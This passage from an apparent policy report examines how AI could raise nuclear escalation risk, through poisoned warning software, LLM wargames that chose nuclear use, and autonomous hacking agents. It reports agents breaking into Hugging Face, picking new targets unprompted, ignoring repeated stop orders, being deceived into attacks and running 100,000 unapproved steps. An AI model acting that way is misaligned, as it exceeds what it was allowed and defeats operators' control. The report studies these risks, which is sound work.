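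Software might also move the decision earlier, before any launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a push to use AI both to predict a nuclear launch and to support "left of launch" operations against missiles still on the ground. Chambers and colleagues see early indicators as a way to give leaders more hours to think, while the New Republic article raises the concern that leaders would use those hours to attack first. A government with more notice could do either. A prediction also can't be proved false within half an hour, as an ordinary missile warning can. If the predicted launch never happens, officials may simply conclude that their countermeasures worked.

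Attackers can also target warning software. Johnson and Krabill describe data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns, so that it makes mistakes its operators may be unable to detect. The attacker may do this a year before a crisis, but the effect comes in the seconds when the system misjudges a launch. They add that an operator who can't see how a system reached its answer may trust it too much or too little. A leader with seven minutes to decide can't find out which, so any trust in the system has to come from tests that officers ran before the crisis.

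### Simulated crises with AI models in charge

Besides sorting sensor data, an AI system could recommend what to do. Two experiments in 2026 placed commercial AI models in simulated nuclear crises to see what they would choose.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios ranged from a dispute over an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival.

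On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked their actions from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They moved at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model was told about the accident.

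Nuclear threats appeared in every game, and many games escalated further. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which they did on about 7% of their moves. When one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

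Deadlines made a large difference in the games, nine of which were open-ended and twelve had a time limit in the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all of its open-ended games against the other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline, sometimes by striking on the last turns after long restraint. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that testers should vary the time pressure.

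A deadline in these games meant that the game would end on a certain turn and whoever was behind would lose. The models had as long to think as before. They were reacting to approaching defeat, which is a different pressure from having seven minutes to read a warning. The games therefore do not show that haste makes nuclear war more likely. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

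The accidents are closer to the problem of automated responses. An accident occurred in 86% of the games, and the other side could not know that an aggressive move was unintended. Some models recognised that their own accident had made them look reckless and decided to exploit this. A government whose software had overreacted might be tempted to do the same, although it would also have reasons to apologise that a model in a game lacks.

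The other experiment used simpler questions and repeated them many more times. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country the model was advising, and sometimes added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models answered each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

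The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, two Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. On average, the models picked a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since the countries have different policies. Adding sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate for three of the models by four to eight percentage points.

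The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and its results depended heavily on their design. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gap arises because a game lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the model more chances to use them. But even with a 2% chance on each of 16 independent turns, a model would use nuclear weapons in only about 28% of games. The rest of the difference has to come from the setting, such as an opponent who retaliates and a game that ends with a winner.

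For this reason and others, neither experiment is strong evidence of how governments would behave. A model loses nothing by starting a nuclear war in a game, whereas a leader who started a real one would lose family and country. The model also learned about crises from text and answers alone, while a leader has advisers. Neither experiment put the same questions to people. Jensen and colleagues list the missing human comparison among their limitations, along with the models' inability to ask for more information or consult an ally. The human players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame faced a different situation and different choices, so their results can't be fairly compared with Payne's. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both experiments.

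The experiments are better evidence about what an official would get by asking one of these models for advice in a crisis. The answer might depend on a sentence in the question or on which country was asking, and in most of the escalation cases the model would not give the same answer five times in a row. Jensen and colleagues found this by asking every question repeatedly, but an officer with a few minutes to prepare a briefing would probably ask once and would not see the variation.

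## How automation makes intrusions more frequent and less predictable

An official who doubts an AI model's advice in a crisis can ask again before acting on it, but an AI agent sent into a foreign military network acts on its first answer before the hacker who sent it can question that answer.

Some researchers expect highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which would run complex intrusions for weeks without supervision. They think these agents would make inadvertent escalation more likely because cheaper operations would lead states to run more of them against military systems, and because people understand the failures of AI agents less well than those of ordinary malware.

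A shortage of skilled people limits how many cyber operations a government can run. Analysts partly blame Russia's modest results against Ukraine on the lack of a cyber force large enough to keep up attacks through a long war. If an AI agent could adapt itself to an unfamiliar network, a government could attack systems that were never worth a year of an expert team's time. Many of these would be lesser military networks, such as those that track fuel or spare parts. Intelligence agencies have probably studied these networks least, so the extra operations would tend to hit systems where the attacker knows least about what else is connected. This is still a forecast, as the rise in AI-driven attacks that defenders reported in late 2026 consisted mostly of ordinary break-ins, not sabotage of armed forces.

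The argument about failures is stronger because it does not depend on agents getting much better. Operators can't predict an agent's behavior from its code, so they learn about it mainly by watching the agent work, and a series of operations without failures may make a government more confident than it should be. Some governments would understand the danger and use an agent anyway, because they could not get the same effect otherwise or because a rival was already using one.

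### Three kinds of target

The same researchers compare three ways an agent's attack might lead to a nuclear crisis, and think the danger depends mainly on how much time governments have to resolve the situation.

Agents could make an attack on civilian systems such as banks or hospitals more harmful. But governments would still have days or weeks to protest, retaliate in kind or negotiate before anyone considered using nuclear weapons, so the researchers expect little change in the risk of nuclear escalation.

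A cyberattack on ports or power grids could be as destructive as bombing. The researchers reason that a government willing to launch one has probably already prepared for a conventional war, as Russia had when its hackers disabled the Viasat satellite network at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. On this view, the cyberattack results from the war, and better software changes how much damage it does but not whether the government decides to fight.

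They worry most about the third target, a conventional military system that shares equipment with nuclear command. If the victim finds an agent there during a crisis, it may take the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike and feel that it has no time to ask.

The comparison is useful, but the reasoning about ports and grids assumes that the attacker meant to cause the damage. If a government wanted only a foothold in a power company and its agent then blacked out a region, that government would not have prepared for war. The categories also overlap in practice. For example, telephone companies' lines may carry warning data.

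The researchers expect agents to change little about deliberate escalation, because the cyber commitment problem would remain and a war would be as damaging as before. This argument is persuasive about bargaining but less so about a war already under way, because the only teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider and colleagues' wargame were those that believed they could switch off the enemy's launch system. If agents gave more governments that belief, deliberate escalation would become more likely too. For now, the isolation of the most important command networks is an obstacle to this, and agents don't remove that isolation.

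### How small chances add up

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each operation against a rival's military has a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000, of touching a system that supports nuclear forces. The figure is invented, because nobody outside government could estimate the real one. The chance that at least one of *n* operations touches such a system is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

For 100 operations this comes to about 5%. For 5,000 operations it is about 92%, although no single operation has become any riskier.

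Better targeting only partly offsets the larger number of operations. If it cut the chance per operation tenfold, to 0.005%, the risk over 5,000 operations would fall to about 22%, still more than four times the risk from the original 100. To get back to 5%, the attacker would have to cut the chance per operation fiftyfold, because it is running fifty times as many operations.

An intrusion that reaches a nuclear system may not cause a crisis, because the victim may never notice it or may notice it when tensions are low. If victims noticed one contact in five, the 92% chance of at least one contact would become about a 39% chance of at least one noticed contact, and only some of those discoveries would come at a dangerous moment.

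The formula also assumes that each operation goes wrong independently of the others, which is doubtful when thousands of them run on one AI model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a blind spot that stops it recognising a particular kind of warning equipment. If it does, each operation has a 0.5% chance of touching that equipment. Otherwise, no operation touches it. The average chance per operation is still 0.05%, but over 5,000 operations the attacker now has about a 90% chance of never touching nuclear systems and a 10% chance of touching them about 25 times.

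That second result would frighten the victim far more than two or three stray contacts. Its technicians would find the same foreign software in many parts of their warning network, which could look like preparation for a disarming attack. Human teams also make mistakes, but they usually don't all make the same one.

### When intruders are everywhere

More frequent intrusion also changes how much officials learn from finding one. In the earlier example, finding an intrusion during a crisis raised officials' estimate of the chance of a disarming attack from 5% to about 14%, because defenders found one 90% of the time before an attack and 30% of the time otherwise.

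Suppose automation makes routine intrusions so common that defenders find an intruder in 80% of crises where the rival is not planning an attack. If an attack were coming in 50 of 1,000 crises, defenders would still find an intruder in 45 of those 50. They would also find intruders in 760 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 805 discoveries, or about 6%, would come before an attack.

Discovering an intrusion hardly changes the estimated likelihood of an attack, which is somewhat reassuring. Officials who understood how common intrusions had become would have little reason to panic over one more. They might come to see a rival's hackers in a military network as no more unusual than its satellites overhead.

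The same change makes a real warning easier to miss. Officials who treated every discovery as routine would be right about 17 times in 18, and people who are right that often tend to stop looking closely. A government planning a disarming attack could hide its most important intrusion among hundreds of careless ones. The target would then enter the crisis trusting a weakened deterrent, which is the situation Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous.

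Officials would also learn less from a clean search. With routine intrusions at 80%, finding nothing would lower their fear only from 5% to about 2.6%, compared with less than 1% before, because clean searches would be rare whether or not the fear was justified.

As automation makes intrusions more common, officials can infer less from each one, but they can recover some of that information by considering which system was breached. An intruder on a military payroll server may mean almost nothing, while one in a system with no outside connection is still rare and alarming, because cheap tools don't get there by accident. This requires knowing exactly where each intruder is and what that system connects to, and a team with a long backlog of cases may not find out in time.

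Governments will adjust to the increase in intrusions at different speeds. One that still judges intrusions by the standards of 2020 will overreact to the increase, and a rival that has got used to it may not realise how alarming its own agents look.

### Code that spreads further than its makers meant

The best-known case of a state losing control of its malware involved no AI. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware struck Ukraine and then spread across the world. The White House blamed the Russian military and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", as quoted in Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). Moscow denied responsibility and called such claims "Russophobic", according to *UK and US blame Russia for 'malicious' NotPetya cyber-attack*.

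Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that Ukraine, presumably the intended target, suffered 80% of the damage. The rest was enough to close ports around the world and cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million. An error of that size would be tolerable in few other weapons, and it happened even though the operation had a clear national target.

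The 2017 NotPetya attack is a good precedent for how malware spreads, but a poor one for escalation because it hit shipping lines and food companies rather than warning centres. The US and British governments took almost eight months to accuse Russia publicly. Nobody needed a faster answer then, but officials with a damaged warning network would need one in a crisis.

A worm like NotPetya also stops when it reaches a machine without the weaknesses it exploits. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, describes a cheap experimental worm that uses AI to make decisions human hackers normally make and spreads between devices without guidance. Not every expert thinks it is cause for panic, and a laboratory demonstration is far from a global outbreak. But such a worm could look for another way in after one flaw is repaired, so the defences that limit ordinary worms may work less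 well against it.

### When operators lose control

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Sceptics dispute the word "rogue". Vishal Misra of Columbia University argues that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test environment (Gulf News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the episode negligence.

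The sceptics may well be right, and their explanation suggests a remedy, since better containment is easier to build than a perfectly obedient agent. But a nuclear-armed rival that found an intruder in its warning network would take little comfort from learning that the intruder's owner had been careless rather than hostile, even if it believed the explanation. OpenAI could also admit the mistake publicly, which an intelligence agency would find very hard to do.

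A smaller incident shows how operators can lose control of an automated intrusion. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes a session observed by the security team Unit 42, in which a model failed to exploit a weakness, rated the target as low-value and looked for a better one without being told to. If a model did the same after a government had approved an intrusion into one supply network, the result would be an operation against a system that no official had considered.

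The same article reports that Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for permission. It deleted hundreds of messages and kept going after she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

The operator of an agent in a foreign network usually can't get to the computer it runs on to shut it down. The order to stop must travel over some connection, and every message risks exposing the agent. An intelligence agency that wants to stay hidden will therefore let its agent communicate rarely, which makes the agent harder to recall. If two governments agreed to a ceasefire, an agent that checked in once a week could keep working for several days afterward. Makers of malware have sometimes built in an end date, as with Stuxnet, which erased itself in 2012. An end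 date limits how long an agent can stray, but not which systems it enters before then.

A third party might also take control of an agent. Il Foglio reports that an agent working for a pro-Chinese group acted on its operators' false claim that a break-in was an authorised security test. If false text can get an agent to attack, a third party might plant text that redirects it. Investigators who traced that agent to the government that owned it would then be wrong about who wanted the attack.

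### Attackers who can't recognise a nuclear network

To stay out of a rival's nuclear systems, an attacker needs to know which systems are nuclear and care about avoiding them. The United States and China, which have large intelligence services, are relatively well placed to know. Russia knows a good deal too, but NotPetya suggests it is more tolerant of unintended damage. Most other states, and nearly all criminals, know far less.

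The researchers who expect highly autonomous agents describe one way the tools might spread. At first only the United States and China could afford them, at tens of millions of dollars each. Within one to three years, Russia, Iran, North Korea and perhaps organised criminals would have them. Three to seven years after the first appeared, a technically able person with a few thousand dollars could run one. The researchers offer this timeline as an illustration, not a forecast. Model costs are falling quickly enough that the later stages could come sooner.

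Less capable agents are already in use. In July 2026, attackers with suspected links to China used open-source agents against Taiwan's government in twelve waves. Il Foglio reports that the agents mapped 21 connected systems from a single entry point and took more than 2,500 personnel files. Taiwan confirmed the intrusion in August without naming a culprit.

Criminals supervise their software even less. In TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the security company Symantec describes an agent that hijacked other people's AI systems to generate cryptocurrency. Its instructions let it take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and the people who wrote them had no reason to think about missile warning. An agent like this enters any poorly protected machine it finds, and some of those machines belong to armed forces or their suppliers.

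In 2001 and 2002 Gary McKinnon, a British amateur looking for evidence of UFOs, broke into American military networks. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021) write in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* that the intrusion took about 2,000 military computers offline for days and compromised air defences and the Atlantic Fleet's logistics. Officials asked who was attacking the United States and who should face retaliation. McKinnon knew whose networks he was in, but someone running an automated tool might not know which networks it has entered.

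Szarejko and Arquilla worry about hackers who work for a state but sometimes act on their own, since the victim may blame that state. Contractors such as QTFY make this more plausible, because a company with several customers may supervise its agents less closely than an intelligence agency would.

More attackers make attribution harder even without better technical disguise. Suppose Russia is behind half of the intrusions that American defenders find during a confrontation with Moscow. If everyone else's intrusions then quadrupled while Russia's stayed the same, Russia would be behind only a fifth, and officials who kept blaming it would be wrong four times out of five. Agents could also make disguise easier, since software can copy another group's language and working hours more easily than a team of people can, though the group's deeper habits would be harder to copy.

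If it is widely known that agents stray and that criminal intrusions are common, a government's claim that an intrusion was an accident or someone else's work becomes easier to believe. This could give both sides a way out of a crisis that neither wanted. It would also make false claims easier to believe, so the victim could not rely on such claims where the stakes were highest.

### Could agents be more careful than worms?

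NotPetya may be a poor guide to how agents would behave. A worm copies itself without identifying the systems it reaches, but an agent can read the documents and labels around it and could leave as soon as it found signs of a nuclear mission. It could follow that rule consistently, which tired people do not always do. Agents might also map a network's connections well enough to avoid the surprises that Acton fears from conventional malware.

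More spying could make a crisis safer in some circumstances, because a government with a clear view of its rival's forces may see that they are not preparing to launch. The benefit is greatest when both sides have such a view and neither fears what the other knows. A weaker state that discovered its rival had been tracking its submarines might instead conclude that the rival was preparing to launch.

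Researchers have started to test whether agents keep to their limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 hacking tasks in which an agent can reach its goal only by attacking a system that a rule puts off limits. The agent attempts each task once without the rule, to show whether it is capable of the attack, and once with the rule written in ordinary language, to show whether it holds back. Caldwell and Harley, who work for a company that builds offensive AI tools, argue that as models master the existing hacking tests, staying within limits becomes the real barrier to using the models.

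This is the right thing to measure, but the tasks are easier than the nuclear case in that the rule tells the agent what is off limits. In a foreign military network, nobody has labelled the server that also feeds a warning centre, so the agent may have to explore it to find out what it does. If the victim's defenders notice this, they will see an intruder searching for nuclear systems.

Testing for very rare mistakes also takes many trials. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb applied earlier to the record of cyber incidents, an agent would need 6,000 runs without straying to show that its error rate was below the 0.05% in the spillover example. At $168 each, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network, those runs would cost about $1 million, which a government could easily afford. It would be harder to build a test network that resembled the rival's real one, because the danger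 comes from the attacker's ignorance of that network.

The United States and China may decide that unsupervised agents are not worth the risk. They could automate individual tasks, such as searching stolen documents, and have people choose each target. That would remove much of the unpredictability while keeping some of the savings. But a government that makes each operation ten times safer may feel free to run fifty times as many, and attackers who never worried about nuclear systems have no reason to slow down.

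## Rules, channels and designs meant to limit the risk

A government worried about straying into a rival's nuclear systems can start by restraining its own hackers, which requires no other state's consent. Acton points out that nearly all the routes to a crisis he describes start when one state enters another's networks. The exception is the false alarm, in which officials blame hackers for an ordinary fault. A state can make the other routes less likely by entering fewer networks and choosing them more carefully.

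### Who approves an operation

Acton recommends that governments take a deliberately cautious approach to any operation that could touch nuclear forces or their command systems, including equipment shared with conventional forces. In the United States, senior Senate-confirmed civilians would approve most of the risky operations, and only the president could approve one that directly affected another country's nuclear command. Planners would have to offer at least two options, including one that avoided nuclear systems altogether. Specialists in foreign leaders would help assess operations, because the officers who plan intrusions are generally not trained to judge how threatening the victim would find them.

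Obama's 2012 directive required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have serious consequences, until Trump's 2018 memorandum gave commanders more freedom. The current rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a plan to enter a foreign warning system would still go to the president.

Acton sees two ways such a process could fail. Whoever decides which operations are potentially escalatory may get it wrong, and people tend to give an obvious, immediate benefit more weight than a small chance of disaster. Forgoing an operation also means losing intelligence, and that loss is greatest in a crisis, when a president most wants to know what the other side's missile crews are doing.

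Approval for an operation that an AI agent will run should include a written risk assessment. The assessment could set out which networks the agent may enter, what the planners don't know about those networks, how the operators would stop the agent, and what the rival would probably conclude if it found the agent. If the rival does find it, an official who has to explain the operation at short notice could rely on the assessment, since the people who planned the operation may be hard to reach.

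This rule would be hard to follow for large numbers of operations. If a senior official spent half an hour on each of the 5,000 operations in the earlier spillover example, the reading would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Officials would probably start approving operations in batches, such as "supply networks", and miss the one supply network that shares equipment with a warning radar. It would be better to refer an operation to senior officials when planners know little about the network, even if the target looks unimportant. Planners would resist this, because agents make it worthwhile to attack poorly mapped networks that previously were not worth the effort.

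Approvals also go out of date. A victim would be far more alarmed to discover the same intrusion in a crisis than in a calm period, so an operation that was a reasonable risk when approved may not be one later. Approvals could lapse automatically when tension rises, so that someone would have to renew each one or withdraw the agent, though leaders would be tempted to renew nearly all of them.

### Limits inside the software

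Approval rules restrain officials, but an agent that is already running needs limits of its own. The safest is probably a list of the machines it may enter, because the agent then doesn't have to recognise nuclear systems to avoid them. Its makers could also give it an end date, make it stop if it loses contact with its operators, forbid it to alter anything without a person's consent, and have it keep a full record of its actions.

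Stuxnet's designers limited it by giving it an end date and making it leave equipment alone unless the machinery matched the set-up at Natanz. It still spread to tens of thousands of computers, many of them outside Iran, where it did little harm. A power company would count that as a success, but a nuclear warning centre would not, because officials there could be alarmed by the mere presence of foreign code.

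These limits make an agent less useful to the attacker. An agent confined to forty machines loses much of its ability to adapt, and one that must keep in touch with its operators is easier for the victim to notice. Defenders who found the agent's record of its actions could probably work out who owned it, though that might be an advantage in a crisis with several suspects. The limits make accidents rarer, but they don't reassure rivals, who can't see whether the limits exist.

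### Agreeing to stay out

Acton also suggests that states promise each other, in pairs or larger groups, not to carry out cyber operations of any kind against nuclear forces and their command systems. If states kept the promise, it would reduce the fear of being disarmed and the danger that a victim mistakes spying for sabotage. No nuclear-armed states have announced such a promise. The closest existing rule is a voluntary one from 2015, when a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. That rule does not forbid spying or mention nuclear command.

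Spying is the main obstacle to a ban on cyber operations against nuclear command systems, because a government that can see inside its rival's command network may be reassured that no launch is coming. A ban on sabotage alone would keep this benefit, but victims can't quickly tell spying from sabotage, so it would do little to calm them. The value of a full ban therefore depends on how often victims catch spies, and the agency that wants to do the spying usually makes that estimate.

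Compliance with a promise not to hack nuclear command systems is hard to check. Inspectors under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, could count the warheads on a missile, but looking for implants would require a state to open either its nuclear networks or its hacking agency to foreigners, which no state would do. If neither side finds anything, both may be keeping the promise, or one may be hiding its implants well.

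Acton thinks states could enforce a ban anyway, because each would be searching its own networks and could answer a violation in kind. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because answering in kind would mean entering the violator's nuclear command system, which is the act the ban is meant to prevent, and probably at a bad moment. The retaliation might also hit the wrong state. If Washington had such a pact with Moscow and found an old Chinese implant, it might conclude that Russia had cheated.

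The parties would also have to agree on which systems the ban covers. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. A similar list of command networks would have to include telephone lines and commercial satellites, and it would help anyone who planned to break the promise. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem to mark hospitals' computers as protected. An emblem on warning networks would turn away agents designed to respect it, but it would also help hostile agents identify those networks.

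Acton proposes that leaders assure each other that only a head of state or government could approve a cyber operation against nuclear command systems. This would show that each side takes the danger seriously. It could also backfire, because a state that believed the assurance would assume the other leader had personally approved any intrusion, even if the code had spread there by accident.

Acton's evidence that promises can work comes from 2015, when Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency found less Chinese hacking than before the agreement, with most of what remained aimed at defence contractors and technology and communications firms. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because counts also fall when hackers hide better, and giving up commercial theft is a much smaller sacrifice for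 a government than giving up spying on its rival's missiles. Acton replies that governments would have a stronger reason to comply with an agreement meant to prevent nuclear war. He concedes that his proposals "almost certainly" would not fully solve the problem. Still, American and Soviet inspections of each other's missiles grew out of a long process that began with a simple hotline.

### Promises to keep humans in charge of launching

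Diplomats have spent far more effort on a different promise, that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

| Date | Text | What people should control | Support among nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty review | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on use | United States, Britain, France |
| September 2024 | Blueprint of a summit in Seoul on military AI | All actions concerning nuclear use | Some, including the United States, but not China or Russia |
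| November 2024 | Statement by Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | The whole command, control and communications system | None voted for it |
| May 2026 | Early draft at the treaty's review conference | Nuclear weapons, at all times | The conference adopted no document |
| October 2026 | Indian statement at the UN | The decision to use nuclear weapons | India |
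| December 2026 | Declaration by parties to the nuclear ban treaty | Nuclear weapons | None, since all nine stayed away |

China accepted only the narrowest wording. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), China declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on a sentence that covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning or planning that leads up to it. India's position, as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), is about equally narrow.

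The General Assembly went much further in its non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanding human control and oversight of the entire command system and urging nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming it. The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea cast six of the nine votes against. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means that China abstained.

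Britain and France voted against a UN resolution that approvingly quotes their own promise. A likely reason is the resolution's scope, since software already helps to interpret warning data and a demand for oversight of everything would invite questions about that software. American objections may be broader. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime" for the technology, although it had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

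The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, also failed to agree on human control of those weapons. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reported that many governments supported language in an early draft on keeping effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and that several wanted it to cover decisions on use explicitly. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it disappeared from later drafts. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That inference goes further than the evidence, because InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language. Even if the language had stayed in the draft, it would not have been adopted. On 22 May the conference's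 president declared that there was no consensus on any final document, chiefly because of a dispute over Iran, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

Governments also mean different things by "human control". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find broad agreement that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions but no definition of which actions that covers. An officer approving whatever the software recommends might count as human control for one government but not for another.

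None of these promises covers cyber operations against command systems. The Assembly listed "intrusion" among the weaknesses of AI that could lead to accidental nuclear use, but it made demands only of states that run nuclear command systems, not of states that break into them.

Promises to keep humans in control could still help indirectly. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, some teams that feared for their command systems planned to take people out of the decision to retaliate. A government that had sincerely promised human control would have given up that option. But North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggests that the governments most tempted by automatic retaliation are the least likely to make the promise.

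### Proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes the G20 will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 is a good forum because six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

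The announcement does not mention nuclear command or military hacking. The guardrails, if governments adopted them, might slow the spread of hacking tools to criminals and so reduce the number of intruders who don't know which system they have entered. They would do little to restrain intelligence agencies, since no government considers its own agencies bad actors. American support is also doubtful, because President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

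Two other negotiations ended shortly before and after Burnham's speech. In Geneva on 21 November, states agreed to keep discussing autonomous weapons for two more years without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports opposition from the United States and Russia, and describes an argument about drones and robots, not command systems. In New York on 4 December, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that the 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their warning was about AI that a state installs in its own system, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

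### Talking during an incident

Officials who find an intruder can ask the suspected government about it, but this only helps if that government responds. The United States and Russia have the most developed channel for this. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices that exchange written messages around the clock. Their main purpose was to let each side announce missile launches so as not to alarm the other. The American office is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry.

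In June 2013 Obama and Putin agreed that their countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres would also carry urgent messages about cyber intrusions. They linked the two countries' computer emergency response teams and added a secure telephone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy head of Russia's Security Council. The Obama administration used the centres in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

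The centres survive, but they have much less to do. New START had produced more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. After the suspension, Moscow said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement, and it used the channel in November 2024 shortly before firing a new missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The cyber channels look weaker. The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, which left the telephone line without its intended user in Washington, and in April 2022 a Russian official complained that the Americans had closed a separate channel for talks on cybersecurity. Buchanan and Cunningham found no dedicated US-China crisis channel for cyber incidents.

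A communication channel is most useful when a victim suspects the wrong state or when code has spread beyond its intended target. It costs little to run, but its main weakness is that innocent and guilty governments would both deny responsibility, so the victim learns almost nothing from a bare denial. A message is more convincing if the sender gives up something valuable, such as technical details that help the victim remove the code and that an intelligence agency would rather keep secret.

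An official who sends a denial may not know whether it is true. Few people in any government know about a secret intrusion, and the staff of a risk reduction centre are unlikely to be among them. An American diplomat could sincerely but wrongly assure Moscow that no American code was in its networks, and if Russia later proved otherwise, it would trust the next message less. Written risk assessments of cyber operations would help if a duty officer could search them quickly, but an up-to-date index of a country's most sensitive operations would also be one of the most valuable documents a spy could steal.

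Hotlines can also be too slow. In the earlier example of states A and B, software on both sides took only minutes to produce a false picture of an attack. Officials would need longer than that to draft, approve and translate a message. A hotline could still help if both sides waited for an answer before putting nuclear forces on alert.

### Building systems that are harder to frighten

A state can also reduce its own fear of cyber intrusion by keeping sensitive information out of its command networks. Acton gives the example of mobile missile launchers. Hackers who get into a command network might learn where the launchers are, but only if the military tracks them there. The United States doesn't track its missile submarines on patrol, so only the crew of each one knows where it is. A state that did the same with its launchers would have less to fear from a spy in its network. But its commanders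 could not easily tell whether a silent launcher was hiding or destroyed, and they would have less control over crews with nuclear weapons in the countryside.

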